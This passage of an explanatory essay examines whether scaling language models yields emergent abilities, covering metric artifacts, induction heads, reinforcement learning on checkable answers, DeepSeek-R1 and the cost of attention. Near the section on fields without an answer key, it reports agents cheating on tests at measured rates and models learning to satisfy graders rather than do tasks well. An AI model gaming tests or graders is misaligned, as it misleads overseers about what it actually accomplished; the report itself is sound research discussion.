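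Multiple-choice tests can create a jump in a different way. A model that assigns a probability of 26 percent to the right option and 27 percent to a wrong one gets no credit, but it gets full credit if the figures swap. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory text, describes the general case, in which an underlying score rises as a·log(s) + b with scale s but the test reports only whether the score has passed a threshold. The result then jumps from 0 to 1 although nothing in the model changed abruptly.

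Schaeffer and his co-authors tested the explanation on four models from the GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. When the answer had four or five digits, exact-match scores jumped as the models grew. The researchers then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, which counts how many tokens someone would have to add, delete or change to correct the answer, and the jump became a smooth improvement. With many more test questions, they also found that even the smallest model scored above chance on exact match.

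They next looked at BIG-Bench as a whole. At most five of its 39 preferred metrics showed any emergence, and two of those, exact match and multiple-choice grade, accounted for more than 92 percent of the abilities that Wei had listed as emergent. The significance of that share depends on how many tasks use those two metrics, since a widely used metric would account for many of the jumps anyway. When they rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice answers with the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the truth, its jumps disappeared too.

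Finally, Schaeffer and his co-authors produced jumps on purpose. Small networks that compress and rebuild photographs improved gradually with size, but counting only the photographs rebuilt to within a fixed error made the improvement look abrupt. This shows that the choice of metric can create a jump, but it doesn't show that it caused any particular one. They acknowledged that large models might still have emergent abilities.

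Critics have objected to how they detected jumps. They used a BIG-Bench formula that divides the gap between the best and worst scores by the size of a typical step between models:

emergence score = (highest − lowest) / √(median of the squared steps)

The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of four models that score 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent. Their scores rise in steps of 5, 10 and 70 points, so the typical step is 10. The emergence score is the total gain divided by the typical step, or 85/10 = 8.5. This is below the paper's threshold for emergence, although most people would call the last step a jump.

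The metric explanation seems right about arithmetic, and it should make anyone suspicious of a jump in an all-or-nothing score. But all-or-nothing scores are often the ones that matter. Someone who dials a phone number with nine of its ten digits correct still reaches the wrong person, so gradual improvement in the number of correct digits doesn't help them. The smooth measure is mainly useful for forecasting, and even that is difficult because, as Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The emergence of sparse attention*, researchers usually can't tell which measure would have shown the progress until the ability has appeared.

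Sheng Lu and colleagues argue that supposedly emergent abilities are a combination of in-context learning, memory and knowledge of language, as *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reports. This may be true, but the sudden onset would still need explaining, because in-context learning also seems to start abruptly.

### Jumps that survive a smoother metric

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, plotted ability against loss instead of size. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on one mixture of English and Chinese text. Models with the same loss did about equally well on 12 sets of test questions, regardless of their size or how much text they had trained on.

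On eight of the test sets, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese equivalent, and school mathematics problems in English and Chinese), every model did no better than guessing until its loss fell to about 2.2. To check whether the metric caused this pattern, Du and colleagues measured the probability that the models gave to the correct option on MMLU and its Chinese equivalent. This probability also stayed flat until the loss reached that threshold, then rose.

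The Brier score did improve smoothly before the threshold, as Schaeffer's argument would suggest, but Du and colleagues make a good case that some of this improvement may be models losing unjustified confidence. For a question with four options, the score adds up the squared difference between each option's probability and the truth (1 for the right option, 0 for the others), so lower is better. A model that always puts all its probability on the first option is right a quarter of the time and averages 1.5. A model that gives every option 25 percent scores 0.75, half as much, though it is no better at identifying the right answer.

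The scores Du and colleagues report climb gradually once they start to rise, though. Their result is better evidence that an ability can be unpredictable than that it is sudden, because someone who had only the models with a loss above 2.2 would have no upward trend to extrapolate.

An average score can also stay flat because changes within it cancel out. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, sorted the 14,042 MMLU questions into ten groups by difficulty and tested 56 models on them. As the models grew, performance on the hardest questions fell and then rose, while performance on the easiest rose, fell and rose again. The two patterns roughly offset each other until both turned upwards, at about the model size where the overall score began to rise sharply.

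One of the hard questions asks where heat doesn't flow from and to, according to the second law of thermodynamics. The right answer is "cold to hot without external energy". On average, small models gave it a probability of 18 percent and gave 29 percent to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be right if the question had no "doesn't". A model that still overlooks the negation will do worse on this question as it learns more physics.

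Wu and Lo then fitted separate curves to easy and hard questions, using only models below the threshold, and predicted the rise beyond it better than a standard S-shaped curve did. But this falls short of a real forecast, because they located the threshold by looking at where scores had risen and chose the shape of each curve to match the pattern they had observed. They also ranked difficulty by how well the small models had done, so some of the "easy" questions were probably ones those models had guessed correctly by luck. Other models would not repeat all of those guesses, which would produce part of the dip.

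### Training runs that differ only by chance

Most plots of ability against model size use a single training run at each size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small decoders from 200 random seeds at each size. The seed sets a network's starting parameters and the order of its training data. They trained the decoders to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers.

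At many sizes, the runs split into one group that could do the longer sums and another that mostly couldn't. As the networks grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result changed from failure to success. A researcher who trained one network per size could therefore find a smooth curve with one seed and a sudden jump with another. The split remained under a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the answer, so exact-match scoring did not cause it. There was also a minimum size, as successful runs first appeared when the networks reached three layers, or two attention heads per layer.

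Training large models hundreds of times would cost too much, so for a more realistic test Zhao and colleagues took the open Qwen2.5 models and reset their last attention layer and output matrix to random values. They did this 80 times and continued the training on news text mixed with 10 percent MMLU questions. The copies with half a billion parameters again split into two groups. One group scored near zero because it couldn't produce answers in the required format, and the other scored at least the 25 percent expected from guessing. All 80 copies with 1.5 billion parameters scored around 25 percent or higher. The experiment mostly tests relearning a format, a modest skill, and it doesn't show that a frontier model's knowledge or reasoning depends on luck to the same degree.

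Across the 80 seeds, the overall training loss had a smooth distribution with a single peak, while the loss on the exam questions formed separate clusters. So models can have nearly the same average loss and still differ in whether they have a particular skill.

Zhao and colleagues trained networks to turn statements into questions ("My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?"). Most of the largest networks learned the rule that English follows, but some consistently applied a wrong rule that also fitted the training examples, and scored zero on sentences where the two rules differ.

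### Attention patterns that form abruptly

Research on how transformers work internally gives a reason why learning might be abrupt. The best-known example is the induction head, an attention head that continues a pattern by copying. Suppose the text contains the numbers from 1 to 9, and then 1 to 8 again. At the final 8, the head attends to the token that followed the earlier 8 and copies it, predicting 9. This takes two attention layers, because a head in an earlier layer has to record at each position which token came just before it. The induction head can then search for a position preceded by an 8.

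*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) found that induction heads form within a short window of training and are connected to the model's ability to learn from its input. The change makes a visible bump in the training loss curve, and networks with a single attention layer have no such bump. In the more controlled experiment of *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), a network had to label an item using two labelled examples in its input. It first learned to pick one of the two labels at random, stayed there for a while, then jumped to 99.99 percent accuracy as the induction circuit formed.

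Zucchet and colleagues use a toy model to explain why learning stalls and then suddenly improves. The network receives T tokens, only one of which matters, and has to learn both which token to attend to and what to do with it. At first it spreads its attention evenly. With 512 tokens, the relevant one gets 0.2 percent of the weight, so the feed-forward weights get almost no signal about how to use it. Attention also gets little signal to shift toward that token, because the network can't yet use it. Both parts improve very slowly until they start to help each other, and then the loss drops sharply.

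The length of the wait follows a formula. It grows roughly in proportion to

T × √d / B

where d is the number of entries in each token's vector and B is the number of times the relevant token appears in the text. Doubling the length of the text doubles the wait, and repeating the relevant token halves it. Ordinary two-layer transformers behaved in much the same way, although the exponents were different. So a sudden ability can be quite predictable if someone knows which attention pattern it requires. For most interesting abilities, nobody does.

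*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found the same thing in language models trained on ordinary text. It studied Pythia, a set of open models with copies saved throughout training, at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs from different random seeds at each size. One test was to continue the repeated numbers with a 9. All ten runs at each of the two largest sizes learned to do this, but some runs at the smaller sizes never did. The skill appeared at random points in training, but earlier on average in larger models. The probability of the right token, a continuous measure, stayed tiny and then jumped between one saved copy and the next.

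To find out what had changed, Baherwani and colleagues compared the first saved copy of the model that could do the task with the one just before it, which couldn't. They transferred the attention patterns of 16 heads from the later copy to the earlier one and changed nothing else. The earlier copy could then do most of what the later one could. It could already use the relevant information, and had mainly lacked the attention patterns needed to find it.

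This also explains how a jump during training becomes a jump between model sizes. If all the models train for the same number of steps and larger ones learn the pattern sooner, some small models will stop training before they learn it. The evidence is good but narrow, because these models are tiny by current standards and the tasks mostly involve copying and completing patterns. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, but also in small models. Nobody has traced the ability to prove a new theorem to a point in training when a few attention heads learned which tokens to attend to.

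### Why loss is easier to forecast than ability

A model can suddenly gain a rare skill without visibly changing its loss curve, because the skill barely affects the average loss. "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" (2022) makes this point about arithmetic, and argues that induction heads must affect a lot of text for their formation to be visible on the curve.

Scoring also makes progress harder to predict, even on a single question. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced how a model's probabilities are turned into a benchmark score, using five model families and a dozen multiple-choice benchmarks. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions unrelated to ARC-AGI, the probability of the right answer rose reliably with training computation (a correlation above 0.75) for about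 90 percent of questions. When the researchers compared the right answer only with the other listed options, that share fell to about 40 percent. Marking each answer as right or wrong lowered it further, and using the Brier score did not restore it.

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions is hard to forecast because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the right option from 2 to 6 percent, as a scaling law might lead one to expect. If the most tempting wrong option rises from 1 to 7 percent, the model's answer changes from right to wrong. This can happen because larger models generally get better at producing plausible answers, and good wrong options are plausible. A forecaster therefore has to predict how the probability of every option will change, but scaling laws cover only the probability of the text that actually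 came next.

This also weakens the case that smoother metrics would make abilities predictable. Such metrics remove the jumps caused by all-or-nothing scoring, but scores can still rise and fall in ways that are hard to anticipate.

### OpenAI's list of losses and abilities

When Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's base models in November 2026, he paired several of them with abilities:

| Loss on OpenAI's code | Ability |
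|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | Productive use of a chain of thought |
| Below 0.8 | "Transformative capabilities" in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 (not yet reached) | More transformative capabilities, which he does not name |

This is strong evidence that abilities are emergent in the weakest sense, because the later models can do things that the earlier ones could not do at all. It is also evidence that new abilities are unpredictable, which Pachocki concedes. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted the pairings, though outsiders could hardly have tried, since OpenAI had kept the losses secret until then.

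The list is weaker evidence of suddenness. Pachocki describes solutions to open problems arriving one after another in a single chat thread, but a steady gain in reliability could also produce that pattern. If a proof takes 200 steps and every step has to be right, a model that is 98 percent reliable at each step completes it 2 percent of the time. At 99 percent reliability it succeeds 13 percent of the time, and at 99.9 percent it succeeds 82 percent of the time. The boundary at 0.76 is not very sharp either, since GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture with a base model whose loss was probably around 0.82.

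The list offers almost no evidence that the models weren't trained for these abilities. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to hold conversations. GPT-4's use of a chain of thought may have been a surprise, but by Pachocki's own account OpenAI then trained for it deliberately, and that work produced the reasoning models. GPT-3's ability to learn from examples is much better evidence.

The pairing is also only a correlation over time. Mowshowitz asks how much of it comes from everything improving at once. OpenAI's models got larger computers, better data, more reinforcement learning and better tools over the same years, and any of these would also line up with the abilities. OpenAI's models kept improving through later training during the flat stretch of the curve, which is the clearest sign that loss is not the whole explanation.

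One way to separate the causes would be to train two models to the same loss in different ways and compare their abilities. Du and colleagues did this on a small scale and found that models of very different sizes had about the same abilities at the same loss, which favours Pachocki's view. But they kept the text, tokenizer and architecture fixed, whereas OpenAI changed at least its tokenizer along the way. Pachocki's post doesn't include such a comparison for frontier models.

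### What past surprises imply about missing abilities

The fourth premise requires only that larger models gain new abilities. Whether those abilities arrive overnight or over three years doesn't affect the claim about AGI, although it matters a lot to anyone trying to prepare for them. The evidence here supports the premise, since scaling has repeatedly been followed by abilities that smaller models lacked.

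GPT-3's developers had a reasonable explanation of why a decoder-only model might fail at the Word in Context benchmark, but the explanation was wrong. A lack of improvement on a task as models grow to their current size is therefore weak evidence that a decoder-only model can never do it.

Chance-level performance on a task is also poor evidence that a larger model will succeed at it. People remember the tasks on which performance rose sharply because those are the ones in the plots. But Wei and colleagues also listed dozens of BIG-Bench tasks on which even the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models performed at chance. They warned that some abilities might never emerge, especially on tasks far from anything in the training data, and that others might emerge but plateau below the desired performance. Du and colleagues likewise say that further thresholds at larger scales are not guaranteed.

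Unpredictability is a reason for less confidence about scaling in either direction, although some people treat it as a reason for optimism because anything might appear next. If nobody can predict which abilities the next drop in loss will bring, there is no guarantee that it will bring the missing one.

Partial credit can help tell the cases apart. If models still fail at a task but the larger ones make fewer mistakes on the way, extrapolation is reasonable. This was roughly the case for arithmetic in the GPT-3 family. If partial credit is flat as well, the curve can't be used to predict whether larger models will succeed, because partial credit was also flat for the Pythia models shortly before they learned to continue the numbers.

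Curves of performance against model size are not useful for judging some abilities. For example, a larger model would not make even partial progress on storing lasting memories in its parameters as long as they stay frozen after training.

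## What reinforcement learning and long reasoning add to prediction

Reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check is the main candidate explanation for why OpenAI's models improved while their base-model loss barely changed. The strict reading can still be correct only if such training brings out abilities that pretraining had already produced and good prompting could also have brought out.

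### Rewarding the chains that work

One round of this training goes as follows:

1. The model receives a problem with a known answer and writes several chains of thought, each ending in its own answer. The chains differ because the choice of each token is random.
2. A checker compares each final answer with the known one, or runs the model's code against a set of tests. A correct chain earns a reward of 1 and an incorrect one earns 0.
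3. The training program compares each chain's reward with the average for the group.
4. Gradient descent makes the tokens in better-than-average chains more probable and the tokens in worse-than-average chains less probable.
5. The updated model starts on new problems.

A widely used version, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), scores each chain by

advantage = (r − r̄) / σ

where r is the chain's reward, r̄ is the group's average reward and σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of eight chains are correct, r̄ is 0.25 and σ is 0.433, so each correct chain gets an advantage of 1.73 and each incorrect one gets −0.58. The larger the advantage, the harder the update pushes.

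This training rewards a chain of reasoning for its final answer and does not grade the individual steps, so a mistake in a chain that still reaches the correct answer also becomes more probable. Over many thousands of problems, these accidental effects mostly average out, and habits that often lead to correct answers, such as checking a result by a second method, become more common.

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for correct answers, whether or not a person would have written them, so it lacks pretraining's penalty for assigning probability to a proof that no one has published. It also adds the search that Sutton wanted, because sampling many chains of reasoning is a way to search for one that works.

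*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a limitation of this method. If all eight chains fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. This happens about 10 percent of the time when the model has a 25 percent chance of solving the problem per chain, and 92 percent of the time when its chance is 1 percent. The training therefore works on problems that the model can already solve occasionally, and there are more of these for a better base model.

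### DeepSeek-R1

The best-documented case is DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek published in January 2025. The company's researchers first applied the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a decoder-only base model with 671 billion parameters, without showing it any worked examples. They rewarded correct answers and a simple format that separated the reasoning from the answer.

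DeepSeek's researchers tested R1-Zero during its reinforcement learning on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Its score rose from 15.6 percent to 71.0 percent. Its chains of thought grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although the training did not reward length, and it began to recheck its own steps. Its writing was hard to read and mixed languages, so for the finished R1 the researchers fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand readable examples before the main reinforcement learning. R1 scored 79.8 percent, about level with OpenAI's o1.

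Some of the rise from 15.6 percent probably comes from the base model learning to answer in the required way, since a base model without examples in its prompt often rambles or ignores the format. But that can't account for most of the gain, because careful prompting never got earlier base models near 70 percent on this test.

DeepSeek also applied large-scale reinforcement learning to a much smaller base model, Qwen-32B, which then scored only 47.0 percent. The same base model scored 72.6 percent when DeepSeek instead fine-tuned it on chains of thought written by R1, a technique known as distillation. A network of that size could therefore reach the higher score, but reinforcement learning alone did not get it there. Much of what reinforcement learning achieves seems to depend on the quality of the base model.

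### Equal loss, unequal ability

Kaplan's article on Anthropic's losses also includes a comparison that bears directly on the strict reading. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the figures:

| Model | Loss of the base model | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Anthropic's own models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses and scored 130, 133 and 140.

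The scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Researchers at Epoch AI set out the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). It borrows item response theory from the design of exams, where a statistician has to compare students who sat different papers. Each model has an unknown capability C, and each benchmark has an unknown difficulty D and a slope a. The predicted score is

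1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

and a program searches for the values that best fit all the known scores at once. Suppose an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 120, a hard one has 150, and both have a slope of 0.1. A model with a capability of 127 should get 67 percent on the easy one and 9 percent on the hard one. A model at 149 should get 95 and 48 percent. Because difficulty and capability share a scale, the index can compare models that never took the same test, and it keeps working when an old benchmark saturates.

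*Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* explains that Anthropic uses Epoch AI's method but adds results from its own private benchmarks. Private benchmarks could let a company inflate its own scores, but Epoch's public scores for the two OpenAI reasoning models, 142.7 for o1 and 147.1 for o3, are close to Anthropic's. Epoch also found that after the first reasoning models appeared, the best score rose by 14 points per year, compared with 6 points per year for models without reasoning training.

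GPT-4.5 scored ten points higher than GPT-4o with a loss 0.028 lower, so better pretraining helped. But o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. Kaplan concludes that a model's loss sets a lower bound on its capability but not an upper bound.

The 22 points may not all come from reinforcement learning, because OpenAI probably improved other parts of its later training over the same period, and o3 writes far more tokens per answer than GPT-4o. Timothy Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that most benchmarks use tasks that are well-defined, self-contained and easy to verify. Reinforcement learning rewards the same kinds of tasks, so the index may make the resulting gains look more general than they are. Like IQ points, the index's units also depend on the statistical model, and a ten-point gain at one level need not equal a ten-point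 gain at another.

### Whether the training creates ability or brings it out

Pachocki holds that later methods elicit what pretraining created, though he grants that progress in methods can make the stages harder to distinguish. The main experimental support for his view comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025).

Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Suppose a base model has a 1 percent chance on each of 100 problems, and training raises that chance to 90 percent on 60 of them but lowers it to zero on the other 40. With one attempt per problem, the base model solves about 1 problem and the trained model about 54. With 256 attempts, the base model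 solves about 92 and the trained model only 60.

Yue and colleagues compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained further by reinforcement learning (RL), on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. They counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. The RL-trained models solved more problems when allowed a few attempts, by nearly 30 percentage points in one case, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. On another, the problems that the RL-trained model could solve were nearly a subset of those that its base model could solve. Longer RL training raised the one-attempt score on the training problems from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, but the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

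Some correct answers could be lucky guesses. On AIME, 256 random guesses would include the correct answer about 23 percent of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the chains of thought behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems. On one benchmark, the base model had answered 25 of these problems, and for 24 of them at least one chain was sound. The programming results showed the same trend, and luck is a less likely explanation for them because a program must pass a full set of tests. The evidence is weaker for the team's claim that trained models only produce chains their base models already find likely, because that analysis covered only two problems.

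Other training methods have given different results. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia reported in 2025 that a small model trained for much longer than usual beat its base model at every number of attempts, and solved some tasks on which the base model always failed. Cai and colleagues kept the training short but addressed the blind spot for hard problems. In each of three rounds they sampled 256 answers per problem, picked ten problems the model could barely solve and ten just beyond its ability, and fine-tuned it on a stronger model's worked solutions to them. Then they ran ordinary GRPO. Across five models, this raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the base models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5.

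Cai's result supports Yue and colleagues as much as it contradicts them. They had found that distillation from a stronger model adds new reasoning patterns, and Cai's small models needed a teacher for exactly the problems they could never solve alone. A frontier model has no stronger teacher, except perhaps human experts.

It's also unclear what it means for an ability to be "already there". A decoder gives every possible chain of tokens some probability above zero, so the base model trivially contains the correct solution to every problem. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this, and answer that their base models succeed within a practical number of attempts. The number of attempts matters a lot on harder problems. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and a base model gets each one right half the time. It will produce the whole solution about once in a million attempts, so a test with 256 samples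 will almost certainly miss it. If practice on shorter problems raises the success rate on each step to 95 percent, the model solves the long problem 36 percent of the time. Pretraining supplied every step, but the ability to solve the problem is new in practice. Yue's experiments don't show this happening, but they used modest amounts of training on small models, and explicitly left open what more would do.

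Even if Yue and colleagues are right about frontier models, their result does little to support the strict reading. Pass@256 counts a problem as solved if any of 256 attempts is correct, and finding the correct attempt takes an answer key. Without the key, a user who asks a hard question has 256 answers that disagree. Prompting can't supply the key. A program could sample a base model many times and keep whatever passes a test, but that falls under the system reading.

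The evidence therefore supports the same-architecture reading much better than the strict one. R1-Zero began as an ordinary decoder-only base model, and reinforcement learning more than quadrupled its score without changing its architecture. A far larger base model might not need such training, and nobody has shown otherwise. But supporting the strict reading would require a base model that matches models trained this way with prompting alone, and the models that made the progress of 2024 to 2026 did not rely on prompting alone.

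### Whether errors compound

LeCun has a well-known argument that long answers are hopeless for any model that writes one token at a time. Let e be the probability that a token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. Then an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

(1 − e)^n

If each token independently has a 1 percent chance of making the answer wrong, a 1,000-token answer is right about 0.004 percent of the time. Reasoning models often write much longer chains, so by this argument they should almost never be right.

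The arithmetic is correct, but the formula assumes that errors are independent, equally likely at every token and impossible to repair. A decoder can't delete a token, but it can write that the last step was wrong and redo it, and later positions can attend to the correction. Only the final answer has to be right. Dziri and colleagues' proof about long multiplication rested on a similar assumption, that mistakes rarely cancel out.

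Suppose the model keeps LeCun's error rate but works in 20 blocks of 50 tokens, checks each block, and rewrites any that fails. Each attempt at a block is correct with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or 60.5 percent. The token counts below exclude tokens used for checking.

| Checking | Chance that the whole answer is right | Tokens written on average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.004% | 1,000 |
| Catches 95% of bad blocks | 53% | about 1,600 |
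| Catches 99% of bad blocks | 88% | about 1,640 |
| Catches all bad blocks | 100% | about 1,650 |

The example is optimistic because it treats every rewrite as an independent attempt. A model that has misunderstood the question may make the same mistake each time and then approve it. LeCun's formula still applies to such mistakes. If one error in a hundred can't be repaired, the rate of fatal errors is 0.01 percent per token. A 1,000-token answer then has a 90 percent chance of containing no fatal error, but a 100,000-token answer has only about a 0.005 percent chance. With checking, the chance of a correct answer still falls exponentially with length, but e now depends on how well the model checks its work, which training can improve.

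Models' error rate per token has evidently improved. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models have written long proofs that passed machine checking, and the software tasks that models can complete have gone from ones that take people minutes to ones that take many hours. A fixed error rate would have stopped this progress early on.

Language models probably learn to check their work before reinforcement learning. Yue and colleagues found base models that reconsidered their steps in some of their successful chains of reasoning, and they cite several studies that trace such behaviour to pretraining. People write "wait, that can't be right" on the web often enough for a model to learn it by predicting text. Reinforcement learning then trains the model to check at the right moment, because chains in which it catches its own mistakes end in correct answers more often and so earn more reward.

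### What it costs to scale

Reinforcement learning provides much less feedback per token than pretraining. A base model learns from 10,000 predictions in a 10,000-token document. A 10,000-token chain of thought is graded only as right or wrong, which provides at most one bit of information, and the model must first generate the chain one token at a time. Feedback per token falls further as tasks get longer.

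Reinforcement learning was cheap at first because companies used very little of it. DeepSeek later put the cost of R1's training at about $294,000, on top of roughly $6 million for the base model. If pretraining costs 100 units and reinforcement learning costs 1, ten times as much reinforcement learning raises the total only from 101 to 110. Another tenfold increase raises it to 200, and a third to 1,100. After that, each tenfold increase multiplies the total by nearly ten.

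The returns to reinforcement learning seem to be logarithmic, as in pretraining. OpenAI said that o3 used about ten times the training computation of o1, and o3 scored 6.5 points higher on Kaplan's index. Toby Ord estimated in 2025, from charts the companies had published, that matching the gain from letting a model think 100 times longer takes about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. If that is roughly right, the fast progress of 2024 and 2025 was partly a one-time gain from greatly increasing the small amount of computation used for reinforcement learning.

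OpenAI's return to pretraining fits this account, though it doesn't prove it. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 on Epoch's index, well above o3. But OpenAI's loss had also fallen considerably by then, so nobody outside the company can say how much of the gain came from pretraining and how much from reinforcement learning. The two also help each other. A better base model solves more problems at least occasionally, which gives it more successes to learn from. It may also need shorter chains of reasoning, since, according to IT之家, Kaplan concedes that stronger pretrained models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

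Besides computation, reinforcement learning requires spending on environments where a model can practise. The text for pretraining came from the web, but people have to build these environments. *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026) describes how trainers teach a model to use banking websites by building imitations that cover almost every step a customer might take. Scale AI, which sells such work to AI companies, told Kantrowitz that reinforcement learning made up more than half of its training work, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. Training that depends on such work is considerably less simple than the recipe in the scaling hypothesis, although the model still learns by practising in the simulated bank, not by being told what to do.

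### Fields without an answer key

Reinforcement learning has the same problem as synthetic text in law and history, where good new arguments are hard to verify. Optimists think the useful habits models learn, such as breaking a problem into parts, noticing a contradiction and starting again, carry over to these fields from ones where answers can be checked.

The gains from reinforcement learning carry over to other tasks to some extent. When OpenAI introduced o1-preview in 2024, it reported that people preferred its answers to GPT-4o's in mathematics, programming and data analysis, but not in some writing tasks. A Scale AI manager told Kantrowitz that there is proof of some generalisation but also "fundamental limitations". He expects models from different companies to diverge according to the tasks they practise. So far the divergence within the index is small. Jaeho Lee gives GPT-6 Astra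 170 on mathematics benchmarks and 164 on software engineering, but answers in both fields can be checked, so these scores are little evidence of its ability in law.

When there is no answer key, training usually relies on a grader, either a person or another language model with a list of criteria. A grader can provide a training signal in any field, but the model learns to satisfy the grader, so if the grader mistakes confident prose for good advice, the model will write more confident prose. The problem exists even where the checks are strict, because a model can learn to pass a test without doing the task. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that when the security company Gray Swan measured how often agents do this, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8 percent of the time across 25 scenarios and Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 4.1 percent of the time,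 while models from several other companies cheated at double-digit rates. If the best-funded developers can't fully prevent cheating on tasks with a definite right answer, it will probably be harder to detect and prevent when the standard is a grader's opinion.

Some work has a right answer that becomes known late or never. A manager may need two years to find out whether a reorganisation succeeded, and a doctor may never learn what happened to a patient. Reinforcement learning could in principle use such outcomes when they are known, but it would get only one reward for an enormous number of tokens, and it couldn't repeat the two years to compare different attempts.

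## Whether attention is the part that matters

People debating scaling usually take the network's design as given, but masked self-attention is only one part of that design, and developers keep changing the parts. If attention turned out to be replaceable, the claim that scaling decoder-only transformers can produce artificial general intelligence would be a claim about a broader class of networks.

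### Attention on its own

*Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced the transformer, but its title is not literally true even of the model it describes. Each block also has a feed-forward layer, and skip connections add each layer's output to its input. In *Attention is not all you need*, Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) analyzed what happens without either.

Attention replaces each position's vector with a weighted average over many positions, and averaging makes vectors more alike. When the vectors are more alike, different positions also choose more similar weights, so the next layer pulls them together even faster. Let r₀ be the distance between the starting vectors and the nearest arrangement in which every position has the same vector. After L layers of attention alone, that distance is at most

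c^((3^L − 1)/2) × r₀^(3^L)

where c depends on the number of heads and the size of the learned matrices. If c is 1 and r₀ is 0.5, the limit is 0.125 after one layer, 0.002 after two and less than 0.00000001 after three. At that point the vectors for "cat" and "sat" are practically identical, and the network can no longer tell its tokens apart. Mathematicians would say that the output has collapsed to a matrix of rank one.

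Skip connections prevent the collapse because they let a vector bypass any layer unchanged. Feed-forward layers slow it down, and layer normalisation, which rescales each vector, doesn't help. Dong et al. saw the same pattern in well-known transformers when they disabled these parts. Their formula has no causal mask. With a mask, the first token can attend only to itself, so repeated averaging should pull later positions towards the first token, which is no better.

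So a stack of masked self-attention layers and nothing else would not be a useful language model at any size.

### What full attention costs

In ordinary attention, each token's query is compared with the key of every earlier token, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. Memory use also grows, because a model generating text stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens. *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* (Dubach, 2026) puts this memory at about 320 gigabytes for a model with 70 billion parameters reading a million tokens.

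| | 10,000 tokens | 1,000,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons per head | 50 million | 500 billion |
| Average comparisons per token | 5,000 | 500,000 |
| Stored keys and values | 3.2 GB | 320 GB |

A text 100 times longer needs 10,000 times as many comparisons, while the feed-forward layers do only 100 times as much work.

*On The Computational Complexity of Self-Attention* (2022) proved that attention needs quadratic time if the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) is true. SETH is a foundational conjecture that, roughly, no algorithm for logical satisfiability does much better than trying every combination of its yes-or-no variables. Dubach wrote in March 2026 that the quadratic cost is unavoidable unless SETH is wrong, and seven months later SETH turned out to be wrong.

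Proofs of this kind go through a puzzle about two lists of n bit strings. Does some string in the first list have no 1 in the same place as some string in the second? The obvious method compares all n² pairs, but a single attention head could also find the answer:

1. Turn the first list into queries and the second into keys, scaled so that each shared 1 lowers the score by 40. Give all these keys a value of 1.
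2. Add one extra key that always scores −20 and has a value of 0.
3. If a query has a partner with no shared 1, the partner scores 0 and easily outweighs the extra key, so the output is close to 1.
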